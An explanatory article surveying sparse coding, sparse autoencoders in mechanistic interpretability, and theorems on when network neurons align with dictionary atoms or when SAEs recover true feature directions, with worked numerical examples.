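# Do proofs that neurons learn dictionary atoms justify sparse autoencoder features?

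## What are a dictionary atom, a neuron and a sparse autoencoder latent?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each a list of numbers computed from the layer before it. Anyone with the network can read these numbers, but they have no labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the numbers represent and how the network computes with them. Since 2023, one of its main tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the numbers inside the first. Researchers hope that each unit of the SAE will represent one recognisable property of the original input, such as being written in Arabic script.

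In a separate body of work, theorists build each artificial data point by adding together a few hidden patterns, and prove that a small network trained on such data ends up with units that point along those patterns. If large networks behaved the same way, we would have some reason to think an SAE has something real to find. Whether this inference works depends on how the hidden patterns (atoms), the network's own units (neurons) and the SAE's units (latents) relate to one another.

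### Atoms

The sparse coding model is an assumption about where data come from. Each data point x is a list of numbers of the form

x = Mz + noise,

where M is a fixed matrix, the dictionary, and z is a list of coefficients that are nearly all zero. Each column of M is an atom. An atom has as many entries as a data point, so it is a direction in input space, and Mz is a sum of a few atoms, each scaled by its coefficient.

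For example, each input might be two numbers and the dictionary might have three atoms, m₁ = (1, 0), m₂ = (0, 1) and m₃ = (0.6, 0.8). If the coefficients are z = (0, 0, 2) and the noise is (0.01, −0.02), the input is x = (1.21, 1.58). Someone who knows only x has to guess both the atoms and the coefficients.

Without the noise, x is (1.2, 1.6), which equals both 2m₃ and 1.2m₁ + 1.6m₂. The first decomposition is sparser because it uses one atom instead of two. Now suppose that every data point in a large collection uses exactly one atom. The points then fall on three lines through the origin, and no other set of three directions can rebuild them all with one coefficient each. The atoms are therefore identifiable, meaning that the data admit only one decomposition of the assumed kind, up to reordering and rescaling. Identifiability easily fails, for example when every point mixes two atoms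 with coefficients of either sign. The points then fill the plane, and any two non-parallel directions can rebuild all of them with two coefficients each, so we can no longer find the true atoms by counting coefficients.

Theorems usually guarantee identifiability by also requiring the atoms to be dissimilar. Similarity is usually measured by cosine similarity, which for two directions of length 1 is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. In the example, m₁ and m₃ have a cosine similarity of 0.6, which is high. A dictionary is incoherent when every pair of atoms has a cosine similarity close to 0. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) calls a dictionary μ-incoherent if no pair's cosine similarity exceeds μ/√n in absolute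 value, where n is the number of entries in a data point. The paper's algorithms find the atoms as long as the number active at once stays below roughly √n/(μ log n), so fewer atoms can be active together when they are more alike.

The model comes from neuroscience. In 1996, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field fitted a dictionary to small patches of nature photographs by minimising reconstruction error plus a penalty on spread-out coefficients. The resulting patterns were localised and oriented, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. The method also recovered the known components of artificial images. In 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the idea inside language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, as did Bricken, Templeton and colleagues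 at the AI company Anthropic in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

### Neurons and superposition

A neuron is one hidden unit of the network under study. The common kind, a ReLU neuron, computes

h = max(0, w·x + b),

where w is its list of incoming weights, b is a fixed number called the bias, and w·x is the sum of the products of their entries. ReLU ("rectified linear unit") is the name of the step that replaces negative values by zero. In the first hidden layer, w has one entry for each entry of x, so it is a direction in input space and can be set directly beside an atom.

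A neuron with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −0.9 has a cosine similarity of 1 with m₃. On the noiseless input 2m₃, it outputs 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. The weighted sum is 0.6 on m₁ alone and 0.8 on m₂ alone, because neither atom is at right angles to m₃. The negative bias brings both sums below zero, so the neuron stays off.

Neurons in real language models seldom respond to only one kind of input. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. A feature here is a direction in activation space (the space of a layer's possible values) that researchers take to represent one property of the input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training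 can produce superposition. They trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest, but when they were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference between them.

A neuron that responds to several concepts does not prove superposition. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in a glossary quoted in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, points out that a layer might have no more features than dimensions and still represent them along directions other than its neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features. With or without superposition, inspecting such neurons one at a time does not cleanly separate the features.

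### Latents

An SAE is an attempt to find the feature directions wherever they lie. Researchers run the network on a large body of text and record one layer's values, the activation vector a, at each position. They then train the SAE to rebuild a from a few active units:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It turns the activation vector into a longer list f, whose entries are the latents, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up one column of W_dec for each active latent, scaled by that latent's value, to give the reconstruction â. Training minimises

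‖a − â‖² + λS(f),

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty S on the latents, with λ setting the balance between them. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, went up to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

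The versions in common use differ in how they keep the latents sparse.

| Version | Latents that stay active on an input | Sparsity penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | all those with a positive encoder value | the sum of the latents' values (the L1 norm) |
| TopK | the k largest | none |
| BatchTopK | those among the n × k largest in a batch of n inputs | none |
| JumpReLU | those above a threshold learned for each latent | the number of active latents |

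Researchers used the L1 penalty first because it gives training a useful gradient, which a count of active latents does not. Shrinking the latents and lengthening the decoder columns to match would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually fix the columns at length 1. The penalty also pulls every active latent towards zero, which makes the reconstruction less accurate. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced the JumpReLU version to separate deciding whether a latent is active from estimating how active it is. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, objected that TopK fixes the number of active latents per input, since some inputs plausibly contain more than others. In their batch version, some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80.

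The decoder equation deliberately has the same form as the sparse coding model, with W_dec in place of M and f in place of z. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth network features", and they aim to learn a dictionary with a column close to each feature. But this sparse coding model of activations does not follow from the earlier model of inputs.

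### Getting from input space to activation space

An atom is a direction in input space, while a decoder column is a direction in activation space, and the two usually have different numbers of entries. If we extend the example to a layer of three neurons whose incoming weights are exactly m₁, m₂ and m₃, each with bias −0.9, an atom has two entries and a decoder column has three. Their cosine similarity is therefore undefined without a map from one space to the other.

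The obvious way to map an atom into activation space is to feed it through the layer. With m₃ at strength 1, the activation vector is (0, 0, 0.1), which lies along the third neuron's axis. At strength 2, the other two neurons have also crossed their thresholds, so the vector is (0.3, 0.7, 1.1) and its cosine similarity with that axis falls to 0.82. So one atom does not correspond to one direction in activation space, even when every neuron is perfectly aligned. A layer with neither biases nor a ReLU would send m₃ to the same direction at every strength. Real layers usually have both, so to argue from atoms to latents, one has to specify the map and show that it turns sparse sums of atoms into something close to sparse sums of fixed directions.

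### How researchers score an SAE

Two numbers appear in nearly every SAE paper. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

1 − E‖a − â‖² / E‖a − E[a]‖²,

where E stands for the average over inputs. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean.

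An SAE can score well on both numbers without having learned the right directions. In the extreme case, Gao and colleagues note, an SAE with unlimited latents could rebuild every input with one active latent by having a latent for every possible vector, and it would reveal no structure. Explained variance can also mislead in ordinary use. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a few huge values put most of a layer's variance along a single direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction, where most of the content presumably is.

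Identifiability does fail in the same setting. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the SAE must reconstruct (1.2, 0). It can use one latent along (1, 0) with value 1.2, or two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with value 1, because their second coordinates cancel. A TopK SAE with k of at least 2 doesn't favor either solution, and different training runs settle on different sets of latents. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that on average 47 of the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model most had no match in a second run. An L1 penalty favors the first solution, because its latent values sum to 1.2 rather than 2. Adding an L1 penalty raised the share of those top 50 latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction.

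The direct test of an SAE is to measure the cosine similarity between its decoder columns and the true features. One way is to find the closest decoder column to each true feature and count a success above some cut-off, such as 0.8. Another is to pair columns and features one to one and average the similarities, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) do in *SynthSAEBench*. Both methods require a list of the true features, which nobody has for a language model, so the test works only on synthetic activations. There, an SAE can explain much of the variance and still recover few of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. A BatchTopK SAE with the right number of latents and the right L0 explained about 67% of the variance, but only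 3 of the 3,200 directions had a decoder column with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

### Alignment, recovery and use

When someone says that a network "has" a feature and that an SAE "found" it, they may be making any of three claims, each of which can be true when the others are false. Neuron alignment is the claim that a neuron's incoming weights point mostly along one atom. Latent recovery is the claim that a latent's decoder column points along one true feature. Use by the network is the claim that a direction is part of how the network computes its output.

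Neurons can align perfectly with dictionary atoms even if no SAE latent matches them and the network doesn't use them. Suppose a layer has two neurons with no bias, whose weights are the atoms m₁ and m₂. An L1 SAE is trained on inputs from a narrow source in which both atoms always occur together at equal strength c, so every activation vector is (c, c). Two latents along the neuron axes would incur a penalty proportional to 2c, while one latent along the diagonal would incur about 1.41c. The SAE therefore learns the diagonal, whose cosine similarity to each axis is only 0.71. If later layers also give both neurons zero weight, the network doesn't use them.

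An SAE can recover directions from vectors that no neural network produced. In the same synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions. The vectors came from a formula, so there were no neurons to align with the directions and no computation that used them.

SAEs became attractive because a network can use a direction that no single neuron aligns with. SAE training uses only the network's activations, not its output, so, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge, the latents could reflect patterns in the text that the network ignores. To check, they set their Arabic-script latent to zero, which made the network worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron matched this latent. Its direction had weights of at least 0.1 in size on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracked it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. It is harder to say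 whether the direction is also a "true feature", because an effect on the output is weaker evidence than it looks. Editing along random directions, which recover no true features, can also change the output in fairly controlled ways. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder columns at random directions and trained only the rest of the SAE, edits made through sets of latents still scored 0.57 to 0.62 on a test of targeted changes to a model's factual answers, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for a fully trained SAE.

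The theorems about neurons establish alignment. People who rely on SAEs need recovery and, for most purposes, use as well. Three gaps make it uncertain whether proofs of alignment give any reason to believe in recovery or use.

One difference is the objective. The network learns to predict labels or the next word, while the SAE learns to copy activations with few active latents, so a proof about the first kind of training does not automatically apply to the second. Separate proofs, including one in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), show that SAE training recovers true directions under stated conditions, but they start from activations that are already sparse sums. Another difference is depth. The neuron theorems concern networks with a single hidden layer that receives the data directly, while researchers apply SAEs to layers deep inside a language model, where each neuron's input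 comes from many earlier layers. The last difference is the data. The proofs assume sparse sums of incoherent atoms, usually with coefficients that are close to independent, and it is an open question how well text, or the activations it produces, fits that description.

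## What has been proved about neurons learning the atoms?

The most detailed proof that neurons align with atoms comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed very slightly to make an image classifier err. Adversarial training, in which the network practises on such inputs, reduces these errors. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) set out to explain why the errors occur and why adversarial training reduces them, for a network small enough to analyse. This required working out each neuron's incoming weights after training. They proved that some neurons end up with weights that are mostly one atom, plus a small remainder spread over all the other atoms.

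### The data and the network

The inputs follow the sparse coding model, x = Mz + noise. The main theorems assume that the dictionary M has as many atoms as the input has dimensions, d, and that the atoms have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. Allen-Zhu and Li write that their results extend to incoherent dictionaries. They prefer the orthogonal case because, if a neuron mixes atoms there, overlap between the atoms can't be the cause.

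The coefficients in z are independent of one another and equally likely to be positive or negative. About k of them are non-zero on a typical input, where k must be below √d, and each non-zero coefficient has a size between 1/√k and 1. The signal Mz has length about 1, and the noise can be longer.

Each input has a label of +1 or −1:

y = sign(w\*₁z₁ + w\*₂z₂ + … + w\*_d z_d).

The label weights w\* are fixed numbers of roughly equal size, so every atom affects the label to a similar degree.

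The network has one hidden layer of m = d^(1+c₀) neurons, where c₀ is a small positive constant, so there are slightly more neurons than atoms. Its output is

f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(wᵢ·x − b) − ReLU(−wᵢ·x − b)],

and the sign of f(x) is the predicted label. Each term combines a neuron with its mirror image, so it responds to an atom of either sign and is zero whenever wᵢ·x lies between −b and b. (The bias, as defined earlier, is −b. The full version also adds a little random noise inside each ReLU, which makes the gradient smoother.)

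Allen-Zhu and Li train the neurons by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. The loss is a standard one for two-class problems, plus a penalty on long weight vectors. They fix all the output weights at 1 rather than training them, and they raise the threshold b by hand, adding a small constant at every step until b is close to 1/√k. They justify this schedule by pointing out that neurons in a real image classifier also become active on fewer inputs as training goes on. They say the analysis extends to trained thresholds when the noise is large enough, but they omit that proof because of its length.

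### What the three theorems guarantee

Theorem 5.1 covers ordinary training, which the paper calls clean training. For k = d^0.36, with enough examples and about d^1.01/η steps of size η, the network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. But it misclassifies nearly all inputs if an attacker shifts each one against its label along the direction Mw\*, by a length slightly below 1/√k. More data or much longer training doesn't prevent this.

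Theorem 5.2 gives the form of the weights behind this behaviour:

wᵢ = Σ_{j in Nᵢ} α_ij w\*_j M_j + Σ_{j not in Nᵢ} β_ij w\*_j M_j.

Here M_j is the j-th atom and Nᵢ is a small set of atoms belonging to neuron i, and the size of this set stays bounded as d grows. Every β is smaller than k/d^(1−c), where c is at most 0.001, and the average β is k/d up to a factor of d^c. For at least order d of the neurons, Nᵢ contains exactly one atom and its α is larger than d^(−c). Because the atoms are at right angles, such a neuron's other components together have length at most about k/√d relative to the large one, up to small powers of d. With k = d^0.36 this goes to zero, so the cosine similarity between the neuron and its atom tends to 1. This is neuron alignment, and it is proved for training that starts from random weights.

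Theorem 5.3 covers adversarial training that starts from the clean-trained network. After roughly k²/η further steps, the network classifies nearly all inputs correctly even when the attack used in training shifts them by up to about 1/√k. If that attack is the fast gradient method, which shifts an input along the gradient of the output, the network withstands every possible shift of up to that length. The total squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their total squared length. The network therefore becomes robust through a small correction to its existing weights, which Allen-Zhu and Li call feature purification.

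### How a neuron comes to match one atom

At the start, each neuron's weights are random Gaussian numbers, so its inner product with each atom is a random draw with standard deviation σ₀. The largest of d such draws is usually about σ₀√(2 log d). By chance, a few neurons have one inner product slightly above this usual maximum and all the others below it. The gap can be tiny. With d = 10,000, the figures in the proof's overview correspond to one inner product above 4.31σ₀ and the rest below 4.30σ₀. Allen-Zhu and Li compare such a neuron to the holder of a winning lottery ticket. With slightly more neurons than atoms, every atom very probably has at least one such neuron. The neuron's large inner product must also have the same sign as the atom's label weight, because the output weight is fixed at 1 and cannot correct a wrong sign.

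The threshold b turns this small lead into a large one. The schedule keeps b just below the winning component and just above all the others, so the winning atom can switch the neuron on by itself when it appears at its full strength of 1. The neuron is then active on inputs where that atom has influenced the label, and gradient descent increases the component along the atom by order η/d per step. No other atom can switch the neuron on alone, so the neuron's activity depends little on whether any other atom is present, and the other components grow much more slowly. Because b rises with the weights, it continues to separate the winning component from the rest.

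All this happens while the network is still at about 50% accuracy. Its weights are so small that the loss has hardly changed. The second part of the proof shows that once the loss falls, the winner keeps its lead for the rest of training. Which atom a neuron learns therefore depends on its starting weights.

Some neurons start with two or more strong components, and under the theorem they may keep several. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that initialization and regularization can produce neurons that respond to several features even when every feature could have its own dimension.

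### The dense mixture

After the winners emerge, gradient descent also adds a little of every other atom to each neuron. Each step moves a neuron's weights towards or away from the inputs on which it is active, depending on the sign of the label y. The movement along Mw\*, a combination of all the atoms, is proportional to a positively weighted average of y(w\*·z) over those inputs. Because y is the sign of w\*·z, this product is never negative, so the small movements along Mw\* add up over the steps.

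A rough count gives the size. A neuron aligned with atom j is active nearly every time that atom appears, so it picks up almost all of the atom's correlation with the label. When some other atom appears, the neuron is active only about k/d of the time, so it picks up about k/d as much. With all label weights set to 1 and the overall scale ignored, the result is

wᵢ ≈ M_j + (k/d) Σ_{j′≠j} M_j′.

The second term is the dense mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li note that clean training would add it even to neurons that began as exact copies of the atoms, so it doesn't come from poor initialization.

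If d = 10,000, k = d^0.36 (about 28), and the unknown constants and d^c factors are all 1, then each coefficient in the mixture is about 0.0028. The mixture's 9,999 atoms are at right angles to one another, so its length is 0.0028 × √9,999, or about 0.28. The neuron's cosine similarity with its own atom is therefore 1/√(1 + 0.28²), or about 0.96. Alignment this close requires very sparse data, because the mixture's length is k/√d. If 100 of the 10,000 atoms were active at once, the length would be about 1 and the cosine similarity about 0.71.

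On clean inputs, the mixture barely changes wᵢ·x. A typical input has 28 active atoms with coefficients of about ±0.19, so the neuron's own atom contributes about ±0.19 to wᵢ·x when it is active. The mixture contributes 0.0028 times the sum of the other coefficients. Because their signs vary, that sum is usually around 1 in size, which makes the mixture's contribution around 0.003. Removing the mixture would hardly change the loss, so clean training does not remove it. The mixture would also have little effect on an SAE trained on clean activations.

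If an attacker shifts the input by a vector of length 0.19 spread evenly over all 10,000 atoms, each atom's coefficient changes by only 0.0019. But these changes all line up with the mixture, so its contribution moves by 0.28 × 0.19, or about 0.052. That is nearly twenty times the effect of a clean input, although the shift is only about a fifth as long. With one neuron for each atom, about 28 neurons are active, and their mixtures together move the output by about 1.45. The output on a clean input is typically no larger than about 1, so the shift can reverse the predicted label. Without the mixtures, the same shift would move the output by only 28 × 0.0019, or 0.05. In general, the mixtures move the output by k^1.5/√d, which grows with d as long as k is above d^(1/3). The paper's example, k = d^0.36, is just above that level.

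Adversarial training puts shifted inputs of this kind into the training data. The mixture then raises the loss, so gradient descent reduces the mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li looked for signs of the same process in AlexNet, an image classifier, trained on small photographs. They could rebuild images as sparse combinations of the filters in its first layer, and they needed fewer filters after adversarial training than after clean training. In the examples they display, they used about 4% of the filters or less on average. The experiment supports the idea that photographs are sparse sums of something, but it can't show that the filters are the true atoms, because the true atoms are unknown for photographs, as they are for text.

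### What the proof leaves open

The theorem guarantees that order d of the network's d^(1+c₀) neurons each learn a single atom. The rest may learn a few atoms or none, and the counts in the proof imply that nearly all learn none in the limit of large d. For each atom, at most about d^(0.2c₀) neurons start with an inner product large enough to have a chance of learning it. Over all d atoms, that makes at most about d^(1+0.2c₀) neurons, a share of the network that shrinks to zero as d grows, though very slowly when c₀ is small. So every atom has at least one neuron aligned with it, but a neuron picked at random from a very large network of this kind would probably not be aligned with any atom.

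Less is also known about the neurons after adversarial training than the word "purification" suggests. Theorem 5.3 bounds how much the weights change and guarantees robustness, but it doesn't show that the neurons' cosine similarity with the atoms increases. Allen-Zhu and Li explain in a footnote that they cannot characterize the final features exactly, for instance by showing that the features match the dictionary. The theorem allows any attack method during training, and a network can withstand a weak attack without losing all of its dense mixture. They write that with a good attack, the mixture should be gone "at least in terms of functionality".

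Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, used nearly the same data model but studied which networks have a low loss instead of where gradient descent leads. Many networks come close to the lowest possible clean loss, including networks whose neurons combine several atoms. But to come close to the lowest adversarial loss, a network must have a single atom in all but a vanishing share of its neurons. They extend the analysis to contrastive training, another route to neuron alignment. However, the result covers only networks in which each neuron contains a limited number of atoms, all with weights of similar size. This excludes neurons with one large component and thousands of tiny ones, so the theorem doesn't settle what happens to the dense mixture.

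### When neurons learn sums of atoms

In the noiseless version of this problem, the single direction Mw\*, a weighted sum of the atoms, classifies every input correctly, so a network could succeed with all its neurons pointing along it. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that separate atoms are better because a threshold on each atom filters out the noise. But their theorems about learning also hold without noise, so noise can't be the whole explanation. The proof relies on the random head start and the threshold raised by hand. Theorems that use other training procedures and somewhat different data reach different conclusions.

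Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, also build inputs from an orthonormal dictionary, with an extension to incoherent ones. Each atom is either present or absent in an input. The label depends only on how many of a subset of k relevant atoms are present. The other atoms are background and can appear in up to half of all inputs. Gradient descent trains the incoming weights, biases and output weights together, although the training settings change between steps in a way chosen for the proof.

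The first gradient step already determines the neurons' directions. The gradient of the loss along an atom is roughly proportional to the atom's correlation with the label. Shi and colleagues assume that this correlation is positive and equal for all relevant atoms, and zero for background atoms. They also set the penalty on the weights so that the first step cancels the random starting values. After that step, every neuron points roughly along the sum of the relevant atoms or in the opposite direction. The background components are individually small but can together outweigh the signal, and a second step reduces them further.

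In a simulation with 100 atoms, 5 of them relevant, the neurons closest to the sum of the relevant atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with it after two steps. A classifier trained on the hidden layer was right 52% of the time after the first step and about 100% after the second. This is successful feature learning but not neuron alignment, because a neuron that points exactly along the sum of 5 orthogonal atoms has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with each of them.

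This can happen even when the data are as sparse as possible. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies inputs that each belong to one of k clusters. Each input is its cluster's centre plus noise, and the centres are at right angles to each other, so this amounts to a sparse coding model with one active atom per input. About half the clusters are labelled +1 and the rest −1. Under gradient descent, every neuron that adds to the output converges to the average of the +1 centres, and every neuron that subtracts from it converges to the average of the −1 centres. A network with one neuron per cluster would classify the inputs correctly and resist much larger perturbations than the network that gradient descent finds.

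Li and colleagues then change only the information in the labels. When each input is labelled with its cluster, gradient descent leads each neuron to a single centre. Other solutions also fit these labels, since the paper gives a network with mixed neurons that fits them almost perfectly. But the architecture helps, because each group of neurons feeds only one cluster's output, and this fixes in advance which neurons will respond to which cluster.

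This result also casts some doubt on whether trained biases would produce the same separation as the hand-raised threshold. In the two-class case, Li and colleagues train the biases by gradient descent, and the biases stay close to zero. Without a substantial threshold, nothing keeps a neuron from responding to all the clusters in its class. The comparison isn't a clean test, because Allen-Zhu and Li also use coefficients of both signs and many more neurons.

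What a network learns also depends on the kind of features in the data. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) assume that each input contains sparse features that resist perturbation and dense features that don't. They prove that a two-layer convolutional network mainly learns the dense features under standard training, and that adversarial training strengthens the sparse ones. The dense part is a small by-product of training for Allen-Zhu and Li, but it can become most of what the network learns when the data contain dense features that predict the label.

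### Later theorems with weaker assumptions

Two recent papers do without the hand-raised threshold and still find that neurons specialize. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, also drop the requirement that the label weights be of similar size. Their target is a number instead of a class:

y = Σ_p a_p σ(v_p·x),

where the directions v_p are orthonormal, σ is a fixed non-linear function and the weights a_p can differ greatly. The network has the same form, without biases, and each neuron's output weight is tied to the length of its incoming weights, so training changes both together.

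Ren and colleagues show that a neuron stays almost unaligned for a long time and then turns quickly towards one direction v_p. The wait is proportional to 1/a_p and is shorter when the neuron starts closer to v_p. Given the same starting overlap, a direction with a tenth of the a_p takes ten times as long. As in the lottery, the starting weights help determine which neuron learns which direction. Somewhat more than P neurons are enough to learn P directions.

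The inputs in this theorem, however, are plain Gaussian vectors. They contain no atoms, and all directions in input space are equivalent until the labels are attached. The neurons align with directions in the rule that produces the labels. So a neuron can point consistently along a direction even when the data are not sparse sums with that direction as an atom.

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) restores some structure to the inputs, which come from K overlapping Gaussian clusters. Each cluster has a centre, around which its inputs lie, and a separate predictive direction, which determines the target for those inputs. In the theorem, all the centres and predictive directions are at right angles to one another. The network has no biases, its output layer is trained from zero, and its incoming weights start random and very small.

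Under these conditions, every neuron turns towards the plane spanned by one cluster's centre and predictive direction. Its starting weights determine which cluster, and each is equally likely. With m neurons, the chance that some cluster gets no neuron is below Ke^(−m/K), so about 200 neurons cover 25 clusters with 99% probability. However, each neuron ends up with a blend of two directions rather than one, and the theorem covers only an early stage of training, when the network's output is still close to zero.

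Abedsoltan and colleagues tested fully trained networks, including cases where the directions overlap. With 50 clusters in 40 dimensions, there were far more centres and predictive directions than dimensions. Among the ReLU neurons that mattered for the output, 22% had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with one cluster's plane, compared with almost none for randomly oriented weights. Nearly all of these specialized neurons responded mainly to their own cluster. With GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, 75% specialized, but only about two thirds of those responded mainly to one cluster. Neurons can therefore specialize even when the directions aren't orthogonal, but most neurons in the ReLU networks did not meet the standard that the theorem sets for all of them.

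| Result | Inputs | Biases | What a neuron's weights approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | sparse sums of orthonormal atoms | raised by hand | one atom plus a dense mixture, for order d neurons |
| Shi and colleagues | orthonormal atoms, each present or absent | trained | the sum of the relevant atoms |
| Li and colleagues, two-class labels | one of k orthogonal centres, plus noise | trained | the average of the centres in one class |
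| Li and colleagues, cluster labels | the same | none | one centre |
| Ren and colleagues | Gaussian, with no atoms | none | one direction in the rule for the labels |
| Abedsoltan and colleagues | overlapping Gaussian clusters | none | the plane of one cluster's two directions |

None of these later theorems proves that each neuron learns a single atom when inputs have many active atoms and the threshold is not raised by hand. They also cover only networks with one hidden layer. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an overview of related theory, describes extending such early-alignment results to more layers as largely open.

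### Atoms that the label ignores

Allen-Zhu and Li assume that every atom affects the label, so their theorems don't cover atoms that are present in the data but irrelevant to the task. A short calculation suggests that training would initially shrink a neuron's component along such an atom. Suppose the atom's label weight is zero, and a neuron responds only to that atom. When the neuron is active, the label is +1 as often as −1, whatever the sign of the atom's coefficient. At the start of training, the average gradient of the loss along that atom is therefore zero, so only the penalty on long weight vectors changes the component.

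Shi and colleagues prove that background atoms get almost no gradient, however common they are. In their simulation, 95 of the 100 atoms were background and each appeared in half of the inputs, yet the neurons aligned with the sum of the other 5. Similarly, in one experiment by Abedsoltan and colleagues, the specialized neurons had small weights on ten input coordinates that had no connection to the target, even though those coordinates varied eight times as much within a cluster as the ones that identified the clusters. In Ren and colleagues' setting, the time needed to learn a direction grows without limit as its weight in the label approaches zero.

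Training can also fail to find an atom that matters to the label. Suppose the label depends on whether the number of relevant atoms present is odd or even, and every atom is present half the time, independently of the rest. Then no single atom is correlated with the label, so the first gradient step has no correlation to pick up. Shi and colleagues prove that when many atoms are relevant, a broad class of learning methods, including the usual forms of gradient descent, needs an impractical number of steps or extreme precision to do noticeably better than guessing on such data.

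These theorems therefore give limited support to an SAE user who hopes to find every property of the input, because they predict neurons only for atoms that help with the task, and in several cases only for sums of those atoms. An atom that doesn't help may still affect the activations through what remains of the random starting weights, but no neuron will point along it. Next-word prediction gives a language model much finer labels than two classes, and the contrast between class labels and cluster labels in *Feature Averaging* suggests that finer labels should separate more atoms. In that theorem, however, every cluster has its own label, whereas the same next word can follow from many different combinations of properties.

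## When is a sparse autoencoder proved to recover the true directions?

An SAE might still recover a direction that no neuron aligns with. Proofs of such recovery build on dictionary learning, the older problem of finding both a dictionary and its coefficients from data alone, here activation vectors. Recovery requires that the true features be identifiable and that training find them.

### When only one dictionary fits the data

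In the sparse coding model without noise, each data point is y = Aa, where the dictionary A has m columns with n entries each and the code a has at most k non-zero entries. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, require that no two such codes produce the same data point. This "spark condition" holds when any 2k columns of A are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The three atoms in the plane from the earlier example satisfy it if each point uses one atom, since no two of them are parallel, but not if each point uses two, since three directions in a plane are never linearly independent.

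Hillar and Sommer prove that, given enough varied data points, any dictionary with m columns that rebuilds every point exactly from at most k of its columns must be A itself, up to reordering and rescaling. All the points that use the same k columns of A lie in one k-dimensional subspace, and with enough of these points, some k columns of the other dictionary must span the same subspace. The intersections of these subspaces then determine the individual columns. The result holds whatever algorithm produced the dictionary, so an SAE with m latents, at most k of them active on each point, and no reconstruction error would have found the true directions.

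The theorem requires zero error, but real SAEs always leave some. It also requires a great deal of data. With random codes, k + 1 data points for every possible set of k active features are enough. That is about 11 million data points for 256 features with 3 active, and about 10⁵³ for 3,200 features with 20 active, which are roughly the sizes in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and stronger assumptions reduce them. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) assumes that A is square and invertible, so there are exactly as many features as dimensions. It also assumes that each coefficient is non-zero with the same probability θ, independently of the others, and has a random size and sign. Under these assumptions, on the order of n log n data points determine the dictionary. When only a few features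 are active at once, no method can succeed with far fewer, because every feature has to appear in the data at least once.

Their argument starts from the list of one feature's coefficients across all the data points, which is mostly zeros. A weighted sum of two such lists is non-zero nearly everywhere that either feature is active. Sparse features are seldom active on the same data point, so the sum has many more non-zero entries than either list alone. The sparsest lists one can build from the data are therefore those of single features.

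### Algorithms with a guarantee

Spielman and colleagues turned this argument into a procedure. It takes a weighted sum of the data's n coordinates, which gives one number for each data point, and chooses the weights that minimize the total absolute size of these numbers. A constraint based on one data point prevents the numbers from all being zero. The procedure repeats this for each data point and keeps the n sparsest independent lists of numbers. It uses total absolute size as a proxy for the number of non-zero entries, as an L1 sparse autoencoder does.

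The procedure recovers every feature with high probability if it has on the order of n² log² n data points and the average number of active features is below a constant times √(n/log n). Algorithms of this kind fail when that average reaches the order of √(n log n). But the result assumes a square dictionary, which rules out superposition, the main reason for using an SAE.

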